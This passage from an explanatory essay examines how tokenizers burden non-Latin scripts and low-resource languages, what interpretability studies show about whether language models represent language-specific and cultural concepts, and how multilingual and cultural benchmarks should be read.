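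The problem was much worse in 2023. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that languages with scripts of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages with ChatGPT's tokenizer. ChatGPT's context window then held only 4,096 tokens, and most test items in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one worked example. Petrov and colleagues, also in 2023, found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. In *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025) tested more than 200 languages on the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared, and counted an average of 357 tokens per sentence in Myanmar script, compared with 50 in Latin script.

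OpenAI then doubled the size of the vocabulary for GPT-4o and kept the new tokenizer for GPT-5. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared both versions on 2,009 translated sentences, along with a tokenizer that the Indian company Sarvam built for Indian languages:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
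| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The larger vocabulary greatly improved the tokenization of Hindi and Bengali but made that of Santali slightly worse. The Santali text is in Ol Chiki, a script that Raghunath Murmu created for the language in the 1920s. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a premium of 8.92 with the same OpenAI tokenizer for N'Ko, a script that Solomana Kanté created in 1949 for the Manding languages of West Africa. Bambara, a Manding language, has a premium of 1.98 in Latin letters. So some of the highest premiums fall on people who write in scripts designed for their own languages.

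Tokenizers newer than GPT-4o's are better for some of these scripts. In Somide's measurements, Amharic's premium falls from 7.36 with OpenAI's tokenizer to 3.05 with Llama 4's and 2.47 with Gemma 4's. Gemma 4's tokenizer barely lowers N'Ko's premium (8.73), but Qwen 3's lowers it to 5.96. Somide compares each language's tokens per word with English's, which distorts the premium if the language's words carry more or less meaning than English words. Churchill and Skiena's figures, which compare whole sentences from the same collection, give Amharic a premium of 5.91 with OpenAI's tokenizer. The kind of text matters too. With that tokenizer, Yoruba's premium is only 1.85 by Somide's method, but Câmara got 3.14 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

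Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its recent Claude models, so Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, sent sentences one by one to the company's token-counting service. The premium, or the number of tokens relative to English, was 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese. But Claude's tokenizer split the English text into about 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers, so a language with a low premium can still be expensive to process.

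Arimbur and colleagues estimate what the premium costs a business with 100,000 customer support chats a month. On GPT-4o, the chats would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. On Sarvam's 105B model, the Odia chats would cost about 5,100 rupees, so choosing a cheaper model can matter more than the premium. Answers also take longer. Models write one token at a time, and at the same speed per token an answer in Odia would take GPT-4o five times as long as its English equivalent. (Several of these writers work for companies that develop language models or tokenizers, but anyone can recount the tokens when the tokenizer is public.)

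### Whether more tokens go with worse answers

The best-known evidence that models understand less in languages that need more tokens, rather than only costing more and answering more slowly, comes from Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025). *The Token Tax* tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. For each model and subject, it plotted accuracy against tokens per word and fitted a straight line. All 50 lines sloped downward, meaning that accuracy tended to be lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. Of these slopes, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for running so many tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points in accuracy.

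All 50 lines slope downward, but this is weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be, because every line uses the same 16 languages. If models in general do badly in a few languages with many tokens per word, most of the lines will slope downward together.

A harder problem is that a shortage of text could cause both the extra tokens and the lower accuracy. The tokenizer learns few merges for a language that is scarce online, so it splits that language's words into more pieces. The model also has less text to learn the language from, so it gives worse answers. Accuracy would then fall as tokens per word rise, even if splitting words did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of splitting from the effect of scarce text. Another weakness of their measure is that languages such as Zulu build long words out of many parts, so they would need more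 tokens per word even with a fair tokenizer.

One comparison in their results does hold the tokenizer fixed. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 use the same one, but R1 had further training in reasoning. V3 scored 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, and R1 scored 23 points lower. The gap was about a third smaller for R1, even though both models split words the same way.

Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between premium and accuracy for GPT-4o across 15 African languages. GPT-4o averaged 37 percent on three tests in Wolof, which has a low premium (1.52), and 59 percent in Amharic, which has a premium of 7.36. Somide attributes accuracy mostly to how much text the model learned from in each language. That is plausible, but a study of 15 languages could easily miss a moderate effect of tokenization. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to, because only one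 of Lundin and colleagues' five slopes for GPT-4o was significant even before correction.

### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

Training several models on the same text with different tokenizers separates the effects of tokenization from those of scarce data. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) is the largest such study so far, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. The models in the main comparison had 1.27 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from the same mixture of 31 languages.

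They scored the models in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability the model gave each actual token) ÷ number of bytes in the text

If a model gives a four-byte token a probability of 1/16, its loss on that token is 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens prevents a tokenizer from improving the score just by cutting the text into smaller, more predictable pieces.

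The choice of tokenizer by itself affected how well the model predicted every language, and the effect was generally larger for languages with less training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training sample made the model worse at predicting that language in all 31 cases. A tokenizer trained on all 31 languages improved prediction for 30 of them compared with one trained on only the six largest, without measurably worsening prediction of English.

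Meister and colleagues found that giving smaller languages a bigger share of the tokenizer's sample made prediction worse for them. They first gave every language except English an equal share in five tokenizer designs, and in all five, prediction became worse on average for the 15 languages that normally have the smallest shares. They then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least training text got the largest. Prediction for Tamil, which received the largest share, worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than for any other language. This is a large change, since even for Chinese, the language most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, the standard deviation across all 54 tokenizers was only 0.062.

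They suspect that the models had too little text to learn the new tokens. A model learns each token's starting vector from the places where that token occurs. Making *sunsum* a single token in the toy example would reduce it from six tokens to one, but the model would have only one occurrence from which to learn the new token's vector. The letters "s" and "u" also occur in other words, so the model has more text from which to learn their vectors. Splitting a rare word into pieces could therefore be an advantage.

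Part of the damage came from repetition, because the models had gone through their training text two or three times. When Meister and colleagues used enough text for a single pass, reversing the shares still made Tamil worse, but only by 0.14, and the harm was no longer greater for smaller languages. Developers often have to repeat text in small languages because so little exists, so the first result may be closer to what happens in practice. Extending the experiment's results to Santali would be risky, since even the languages with the least text in it, Tamil and Bengali, have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers.

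Predicting text well also doesn't guarantee answering questions well. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) studied 159 small models in nine languages. In one set of 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, average scores varied by 4.5 percentage points. But none of 29 tokenizer measurements, including tokens per word, reliably predicted which models would do better. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, and most measurements correlated with higher scores on some tests and lower scores on others.

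This seems to contradict Meister and colleagues, who used nine such measurements for each language to pick the better of two tokenizers 89 percent of the time. But they were predicting bits per byte within one family of models, while Lopardo and colleagues were predicting test scores across three families. Meister and colleagues also found that tokenizers that use fewer tokens for a language tended to go with better prediction, but this link mostly disappeared once they accounted for how much text each model had seen. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens sees less text when each sentence takes more tokens. Some of the harm to learning may therefore be another cost, which a developer could offset by paying to train on more text, if it exists.

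### Whether a model can form a concept from fragments

English gives good reason to think that a model can represent a concept that has no single word or token of its own. Byte-pair encoding normally does not merge text across spaces, so "sexual harassment" and "postpartum depression" each take at least two tokens. Models still learn what such phrases mean, because each layer combines information from neighboring tokens.

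Fragments smaller than a character are a harder case. Churchill and Skiena tried to replace each character that Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, receives as several tokens with a single new token, built from the existing tokens most similar to it. When they judged similarity by the starting vectors, the method failed for Amharic. The model's final internal states with and without the new tokens had a similarity of only 0.06, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. When they judged it by the last layer instead, the result rose to 0.62. They infer that the model combines the pieces into something meaningful as the text passes through its layers. The measure is crude, and they warn that even 0.999 would mean little by itself.

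The pieces also rarely match the meaningful parts of a word, such as "un" and "ed" in "unrelated". In Hindi and Marathi, Arimbur and colleagues found that at most 35 percent of the cuts any tested tokenizer made within words fell at the boundaries between such parts. It is unclear how much this matters, because Lopardo and colleagues list about as many studies that found no benefit from cutting at these boundaries as studies that found one.

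The established harms of tokenization are higher prices, slower answers and less room in the context window. Its effect on concepts is uncertain, since none of these experiments tested whether a model had a particular concept, but it is probably smaller than the effect of missing text. The most likely exceptions are languages like Santali, where a tokenizer breaks up nearly everything and there is little text from which to learn how the pieces fit together.

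A user can explain an unfamiliar concept in the prompt if the explanation fits in the model's context window. In 2023, a Santali speaker's whole exchange with ChatGPT had to fit into the equivalent of about 320 English tokens, which could have kept a concept out of the conversation. With GPT-4o the equivalent is about 9,300 tokens, which is plenty for an explanation. Cost might still matter indirectly, by pushing people to write differently. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Telugu typed in Latin letters took only a quarter as many tokens as Telugu in its own script. Someone who switched to English to save money would stop using Telugu words altogether.

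### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to include more languages when building the tokenizer. Serval trained tokenizers on mixtures of English and French and found that raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Going from a quarter to three quarters reduced French tokens by only another 2 percent and increased English tokens by 4 percent. Ahia and colleagues had already found that equal shares do not produce equal premiums, since differences between scripts remained even when they trained tokenizers on the same content in each language. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes changing the algorithm to favor merges for the languages it compresses worst. Given Meister and colleagues' results, however, a lower premium may not mean a better model.

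A tokenizer can also help languages its developers did not have in mind. Tucano's tokenizer, built from Portuguese, needs about 24 percent fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than the best global tokenizer Câmara tested, although it erases much of the text in other scripts.

Developers can add tokens to a finished model, though this has worked less well so far. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen 3 and lowered the premium only from 1.56 to 1.43. Churchill and Skiena's best method gives each new token the average of the vectors of its pieces. It preserved the model's internal states well for Traditional Chinese (0.98) but much less well for Amharic (0.62). The model may also divide its predictions between the new token and the old pieces, so that neither is chosen when it should be. Churchill and Skiena suggest using the added tokens for reading but not for writing.

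Byte-level models do without a fixed vocabulary. The Byte Latent Transformer (Pagnoni et al., 2024) groups bytes into patches as it reads, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. This removes the competition for places in a vocabulary, but a Hindi character still takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proposes switching between UTF-8 and UTF-16, an encoding that stores most common characters in two bytes, to narrow that gap.

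Unequal pricing is the easiest harm to fix, because a company could charge differently without changing the model. Charging by the character would not be enough, since Petrov and colleagues found that disparities remain. Câmara, whose company develops language models, proposes charging for a license or a completed task instead.

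## Whether the concepts are represented inside the model

Even when a concept appears often in the training text and is easy to tokenize, a model may fail to represent it, or may represent it but never express it in an answer. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by examining the model's internal states. Much of this work began by asking whether a model works internally in English when it answers in another language, such as French or Korean. If it does, a concept with no English word might get lost.

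### Reading an internal state as a word

After its last layer, a model converts the internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most common way to interpret an earlier state is to apply this final step too soon, a method that researchers call the logit lens:

probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here *h* is the internal state at some layer, and "norm" rescales it as the model would before its final step. *W* is a table with one row of numbers for each token, and "softmax" turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The most probable token is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

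In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate states into words, to four open models. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote "eau" in a French sentence about a boat on calm water, some of its earlier layers decoded to the English "water". The same happened with the French words for "lake" and "sun", but not with grammatical words such as "du" and "le". Schut and colleagues then had each model generate 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it did for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English, and for 41 percent in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages.

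Schut and colleagues also built steering vectors for topics such as animals and added them while the models wrote. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. If the models worked in a language-neutral space, vectors from any language should work about equally well, so the researchers conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English.

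### Evidence for a shared space

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents some concepts with the same internal features across languages. The researchers broke the model's internal states into features, which are patterns that a person can inspect, and asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. They triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

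The shared features in Haiku still tended to connect more directly to English output words than to words in other languages. This may explain much of what the logit lens shows, because the lens relies on the same final step of turning features into words. If a shared feature for water connects most strongly to the word "water", the lens will show the English word even though the feature isn't specific to any language. The steering result is harder to explain this way, but a vector made from English may be more precise because the models learned from much more English.

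The best evidence that a shared space doesn't depend on English comes from models that never saw any. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on mixtures of five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent. They trained another on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They then scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

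score = −Σ p × log p

where *p* is the share of the feature's activity that falls in one language. After rescaling, a feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to every language scores 1. In all the 12-layer models, including the one without English, the scores were highest in the middle layers. The first and last layers were more specific to one language. These models had only about 178 million parameters, but the same pattern appeared in a version of Llama several times larger.

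Newer models also seem to share more between languages than older ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 open models, from the first Llama to Gemma 3, in six languages. They looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changed a model's output, and counted how many mattered in all six languages and how many in only some. Within each series of models, the proportion of shared neurons rose from one generation to the next, closely matching the rise in scores on multilingual tests. However, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that when models solve mathematics problems, their internal states in widely used languages are the most similar to those in English. It interprets this as a sign that these languages converge on an English-centered pathway.

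Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three of them to the same internal states: the plain logit lens; the tuned lens, which first learns to correct for the differences between earlier layers and the last one; and a method that estimates which language's typical region of the space a state falls in, without decoding any words. The plain lens showed the most English, while the other two favored the languages of the task. Nobody can observe the "true" language of an internal state, so Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which method is right, or whether any of them is.

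They had also expected post-training to push models toward English, because post-training data are often less multilingual, but they found little change. Mor-Lan and colleagues, however, found that post-training made American answers more common. The American default therefore probably has some cause other than a switch to English inside the model.

The evidence as a whole suggests that the middle layers of current models are largely shared between languages, but that English has an advantage, which varies between models and is strongest near the output.

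### What this means for concepts that English lacks

An English-centered space would be less of a problem than it sounds. The logit lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary, so if a state represented the second sense of *gigomanjanghada* (puffed up because everything is going one's way), the lens might well display "proud", the nearest word available. But a state consists of thousands of numbers, and it can represent the run of success as well as the pride. When older software translated from French to Italian through English, it produced an English sentence, which lost the distinction between a male and a female cousin. A language model writes no English sentence in its middle layers, so it need not lose what English leaves out.

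A representation space shared across languages could still favor some cultures over others. Models learn the distinctions that help them predict text, and most of that text is in English. A distinction that matters only to Akan writers improves very few predictions, so a model may represent it poorly even if the space isn't specific to any language.

The experiments on shared spaces can't settle this because they mostly used ideas that every language tested can express, such as water, smallness, the days of the week, and the capital of Canada. Harrasse and colleagues report one suggestive exception. In a model trained on equal amounts of each language, some Arabic features connected *qalb*, "heart", with an older sense of change or transformation, a link the English word doesn't have. However, the Arabic words for "heart" and "turning over" are spelled the same without vowel marks, so the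 model may only have learned that one string of letters appears in two kinds of context.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found 540 features that respond to a single language, among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Most were in the middle and late layers. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting that language and had relatively little effect on the others. These features mark the language itself, not ideas that are special to its speakers. Two of the English ones, for example, respond to things like conjunctions, dates and filler words. To qualify, a feature had to be active in at least 98 percent of the examples in some language. A feature for *sunsum* would not qualify, because most Akan sentences are about something else.

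A model can also fail to convert an idea from the shared space into the output language. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The middle layers decoded to "Ottawa", in English, but the model output the Chinese for "Toronto". They found repeated failures of this kind on questions that Llama 2 and a smaller model, BLOOM, could answer in English. Both models are old, and modern ones would surely get this question right in Chinese. The case still matters for smaller languages, where it makes a wrong answer weak evidence that the model lacks the idea.

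### Emotion words without a counterpart

The Korean and English emotion words discussed earlier are a more direct test. To find each word's nearest neighbor in the other language, Jung and colleagues used a similarity score that corrects for crowding:

score(k, e) = 2 × cos(k, e) − r(k) − r(e)

Here *k* and *e* are the vectors of a Korean and an English word, and cos(k, e) is 1 if they point in the same direction. r(k) is the average similarity between the Korean word and its ten nearest English words, and r(e) is the same for the English word and its nearest Korean words. The correction is needed because some words are fairly close to everything.

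Suppose both averages are 0.5. A Korean word with a good English translation might have a similarity of 0.8 to that translation, which gives a score of 0.6 (1.6 − 1.0). A gap word, which has several mediocre neighbors but none that stands out, might have a similarity of only 0.6 to its nearest English word, which gives a score of 0.2 (1.2 − 1.0).

Given one gap word and one ordinary word picked at random, the classifier built on these scores would rate the gap word as more likely to be a gap 81 percent of the time in Korean and 76 percent in English. It found 26 of the 27 English gap words, missing only "lovesick", possibly because the word is a compound and averaging the vectors of its parts hides what they mean together.

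The gap words differed from the other words in both directions, so weak knowledge of Korean can't fully explain the difference. Comparing them with equally rare words that do have translations would help show whether rarity explains the rest.

Even a perfect score would not show what the model has learned about the word's meaning. The model could give *gigomanjanghada* a position of its own and still define it as "arrogant". The best separation for English words came from the first layer of a small model, where the state includes very little context, so it probably reflects how the model stores the word more than how well it can use the concept. The test also covered only 19 Korean gap words and 27 English ones, all adjectives.

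### Gods and heroes from ten traditions

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tried to find out whether models lack cultural knowledge or have it and fail to express it. They started from a standard index of motifs in folklore and chose 27 roles, such as the sun god and the figure who steals fire. They then identified who or what fills each role in Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian tradition. This makes 270 entries, including four that record that a tradition has no such figure. They tested 18 open models, from about 1 billion to 34 billion parameters, in three ways:

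- **Probing.** The model received a sentence such as "Väinämöinen embodies the role of", followed by a description of the role but no mention of the culture. A linear probe then tried to identify the culture from the internal state at the name. At the best layer of each model, it was right 79 percent of the time on average.
- **Choosing.** The model saw the ten names that fill the same role in the ten traditions and had to pick the one from a given tradition. It was right 67 percent of the time.
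- **Producing.** The prompt named the tradition and described the role, and the model had to supply the name. It was right 26 percent of the time.

Guessing would get 10 percent in the first two tests. Chelombitko and colleagues combined the first and third in a table with four cells:

| | Model produces the right name | Model produces a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the culture | Preserved | Decoding-suppressed (65%) |
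| Probe gets the culture wrong | Surface luck | Representationally flat (18%) |

The decoding-suppressed cell was the largest in every model. The two cells with wrong names total 83 percent, leaving 17 percent for right names rather than 26, so the table apparently counts correct answers more strictly. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states distinguish the cultures, but that the models fail to put this knowledge into words and default to better-known traditions.

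The conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports, because the probe and the model had different tasks. The probe was given a name and had to identify where it came from, while the model was given a place and had to produce a name. Many people could guess that Väinämöinen is Finnish but could not name any figure from Finnish mythology. Their correct guess would not show that they know the mythology and merely fail to express it.

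A probe can also do well without any knowledge of mythology, because the spelling of a name often indicates its culture. A classifier that saw only short sequences of letters from each name identified the culture 60 percent of the time. Probes of the models' internal states scored 19 points higher on average, though this figure is slightly inflated because it comes from each model's best layer. Seventeen of the 18 models beat the spelling baseline by more than chance would explain.

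The results for individual models are even harder to reconcile with the conclusion:

| Model | Probe identifies the culture | Model chooses the right name | Model produces the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 60% | 18% |
| Phi-4 14B | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |

The probe scores 14 points lower on Gemma 4 31B than on Llama 3.2 3B, even though Gemma chooses and produces far more of the right names. If the probe measured what a model knows about these traditions, it should score higher on Gemma, so its score is a poor indicator of the knowledge a user would need.

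The choosing test is better evidence. All ten options fill the same role, so a model can't succeed by matching the topic. The best models were right about 95 percent of the time. This result supports a modest version of the conclusion, that models associate many names with the right tradition but often can't recall them. But spelling could help here too, since the prompt includes the names.

Some answers marked wrong may have been right. The published answer key describes one role as the "thunder-god's weapon" but gives Zeus as the Greek answer. If the prompts used this wording, a model that answered "thunderbolt" would have been marked wrong. Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge that other entries are contested. The key gives Thor for a role that they describe elsewhere as the supreme sky god, although they note that the chief Norse sky god is Odin.

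The models also don't seem to default much to dominant traditions when they answer wrongly. When a model failed on all five phrasings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time. A model that always defaulted to Zeus would have repeated itself. The models favored one tradition more clearly in the choosing test, where they picked the Greek counterpart in 49 percent of errors about Roman figures, but this is hardly surprising given how much Greek and Roman mythology overlap.

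Chelombitko and colleagues have stronger evidence that some knowledge goes unused. They asked for each name in both English and the tradition's own modern language, and counted it as recovered if either language produced it. The share of names recovered was 8 percentage points higher than with the better language alone. A model that gives the name in Finnish but not in English must have learned it. They also copied internal states from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another. The effect on which name the model preferred grew through the middle layers and peaked in the last quarter of the network, so information about culture affects the answer there.

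They infer that more training text would help little in the decoding-suppressed cases. This doesn't follow if the problem is recall, because a model may learn to recognize a name from a few mentions but need many more to produce it on request. In that case, more text about Finnish mythology might help.

All ten traditions in the study have a large scholarly literature, much of it in English, and the study leaves out sub-Saharan African, Native American, Polynesian and Australian traditions. On the first view, models lack concepts that people have rarely written down, so we would still expect them to know something about Egyptian gods. The result is therefore not evidence against that view.

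CultureScope, a method that Haeun Yu and colleagues published in 2025, tests for a different kind of failure, in which a model mixes up one culture with another. According to Chelombitko and colleagues, it copies internal states to extract a model's knowledge of everyday life in various cultures, then scores how far less-documented cultures have become entangled with dominant ones. If a model's representation of one country's weddings were mixed up with another's, the distortion would exist before the model produced a word. Yu and colleagues also report that cultures with very little text are less susceptible to this bias, because the model contains less knowledge about them.

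The two studies can both be right, because one covers open-ended knowledge of daily life and the other covers proper names. Together they suggest that whether a model represents a culture's concepts may depend on how much people have written about that culture. A model may contain information about a well-documented tradition but fail to retrieve parts of it, mix up a less-documented tradition with its better-known neighbors, and contain almost nothing about one that hardly appears in its training text.

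### What happens when a model receives a false norm

Arif and colleagues wrote CultureLens, a benchmark of scenarios about the customs of 75 countries. These scenarios are a better test than names because the model has to apply a custom to a situation, as with the Indonesian host who should put a present aside. Three models, with 8, 12 and 27 billion parameters, answered each scenario in their own words and also chose between two courses of action.

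With the country named, the models chose the right action in 76 to 87 percent of scenarios but produced it in only 58 to 75 percent. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave in open conversation. This is true of the raw scores, but a model that knows nothing gets half of the two-option questions right. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, then

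share it knows = 2 × (share it chooses correctly) − 1

Correcting for guessing gives about 51, 67 and 75 percent for the three models, compared with 58, 63 and 75 percent when they answered in their own words. The correction is rough, because a wrong option that matches an American habit may attract more than half of the guesses. Still, lucky guesses could account for most of the gap between choosing an answer and producing one. Guessing explains very little of the gap in the mythology study, which had ten options.

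Arif and colleagues also looked for the Anglophone default inside the models by measuring how far naming a country in the prompt moved the internal state just before the answer. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, which is consistent with a default to an American setting. The further a country's name moved the state, the more it improved the answers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. All the prompts were in English, so a default toward English-speaking countries is partly to be expected. The states also contained some information about how countries differ. Countries whose people gave similar answers in the World Values Survey tended to have similar states, though the correlations were moderate (0.28 to 0.52).

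Their most informative experiment was the one in which they stated a false norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately, and then blocked the model from reading it. They divided the results according to whether the model had answered the scenario correctly when it had only the country's name. The figures are the percentage of answers that fit the real custom:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
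|---|---|---|
| Model knew the norm, false norm stated | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Model knew the norm, false norm blocked | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Model did not know the norm, false norm stated | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Model did not know the norm, false norm blocked | 13.9 | 25.8 |

Blocking the false norm mostly restored answers that the model could already give. In Llama, the norm took effect mainly in four of the 32 layers, and blocking it in only those four recovered 73 percent of the benefit of blocking it in all 32.

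True and false norms in the prompt influenced the answer at the same layers, and the models did little to check either against what they had learned in training. How a norm was presented affected the answers more than whether it was true. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 8 percent of answers matched the real norm. When the user added a note of doubt, the share rose to between 43 and 91 percent, depending on the model.

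This matters for marginalized groups because chatbots increasingly look things up before they answer. If a model retrieves an article that describes a group using an old stereotype, it may well repeat the stereotype even though it learned a more accurate description in training. The distortion would then come from the article and the model's deference to it. The same deference can also help a woman who explains a custom of her own community, because she will probably get an answer that takes it seriously even if the model has never encountered it.

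### What probes can prove

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, or that isn't about the concept being tested. The letters of a name were enough to identify its culture most of the time, so any probe for a cultural concept needs to be compared with how well the concept can be predicted from the wording alone.

Arif and colleagues trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the model would resist a false norm. The probe scored between 0.79 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, and a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt scored 0.14 to 0.23 lower. All three models represented some conflict between the false norm and the country, but the signal was strong enough to affect the answers much only in Qwen, the largest.

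Changing a model's internal state is more convincing than reading it, because the answer changes only if the model was using what the researcher altered. The blocking experiment is therefore better evidence about concepts than the mythology probe. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because a simple classifier detects a concept only if one direction in the state separates the cases, and the model may represent the concept in a more complicated way.

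Nearly all of these experiments used open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, since outsiders can't examine the internal states of the leading commercial models. Within a model family, larger models generally recalled more names, and the largest of the three models in CultureLens resisted false norms best, so the strongest current systems may well do better than the models tested here. The experiments also dealt with languages, countries and ancient traditions, and a country is a poor substitute for a marginalized group. The Cultural Atlas, the source of all the norms in CultureLens, describes a country's customs rather than what its minorities experience.

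A similar method could test for the concept that Carmita Wood needed. A researcher could write pairs of workplace stories in nearly the same words, one describing harassment and the other an awkward but harmless friendship, without using the phrase "sexual harassment". The researcher could then train a probe on stories set in some workplaces and test it on stories set in others. If the probe could tell the two kinds of story apart, and if erasing that information made the model stop advising the woman that she had good reason to leave, the model would have at least part of the concept and be using it. Women who have been harassed should have a large say in which stories are labeled as harassment, because a probe can only find the distinction in its labels.

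## What tests across languages and cultures show

Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions and marking its answers, even without access to its internal states. Researchers have built many tests across languages and cultures this way. The meaning of a good score depends mostly on where the questions came from.

### Exams

The simplest method is to translate an English exam. MMLU, a standard test from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) offers it in 42 languages, using professional translators for 14 of them, volunteers for 11 and machine translation for 16. The Yoruba version still includes a question about how American expansion changed after 1865.

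Singh and colleagues asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 of the English questions. By their count, 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the labels for culture, 86.5 percent were "Western" and 0.7 percent were Indigenous. The 28 percent is a generous estimate, because under the instructions David Hume's philosophy counted as cultural knowledge, and miles and gallons counted as regional knowledge. Even so, the exam contains almost nothing from most of the world's cultures. A high score in Yoruba shows that a model can answer questions in Yoruba that English speakers chose, but it is very little evidence about the concepts of Yoruba speakers.

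Other researchers collect exams that people wrote in their own languages. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries and 44 languages. Its sources include university entrance exams, medical and legal licensing exams, and driving tests. A typical item is a legal question whose correct answer differs between Greek and Russian because the law differs.

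About a third of the exam questions, such as those in mathematics and physics, need no local knowledge, and only 16 percent concern a region's culture or history. Exams reflect what the authorities who set them consider worth knowing, so they may leave out much of what a country's minorities know.

If models have local knowledge but don't use it by default, naming the region in the prompt should improve their scores. It didn't help GPT-4o, which scored 77.3 percent without the region's name and 76.2 percent with it. But this is weak evidence against the second view, because an exam question in Greek about Greek law already makes the country obvious.

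### Everyday life and manners

In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested knowledge that people rarely write down. They compiled 500 questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each of 16 countries or regions answered them, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. The 16 models averaged 79 percent on questions about the United States in English and 12 percent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. For places with low-resource languages, models did better when the questions were in English, so the models' weak Amharic probably explains part of the Ethiopian result.

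Myung and colleagues removed questions from *BLEnD* that could apply to only one country, so that they could ask the same ones everywhere. *BLEnD* therefore can't test for a concept that only one culture has, such as the Akan idea of *ntoro*. Even a perfect score would not be evidence against the view that models lack such concepts.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. People wrote the questions from their own experience, tried them on a model, and revised them to make them harder. One is "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" (They leave a packet of tissues.) OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6 percent on the multiple-choice version, close to the human score of 92.4 percent. It scored 61.4 percent on a stricter version, in which the model judged each of the four options true or false separately and got credit only if all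 four judgments were right.

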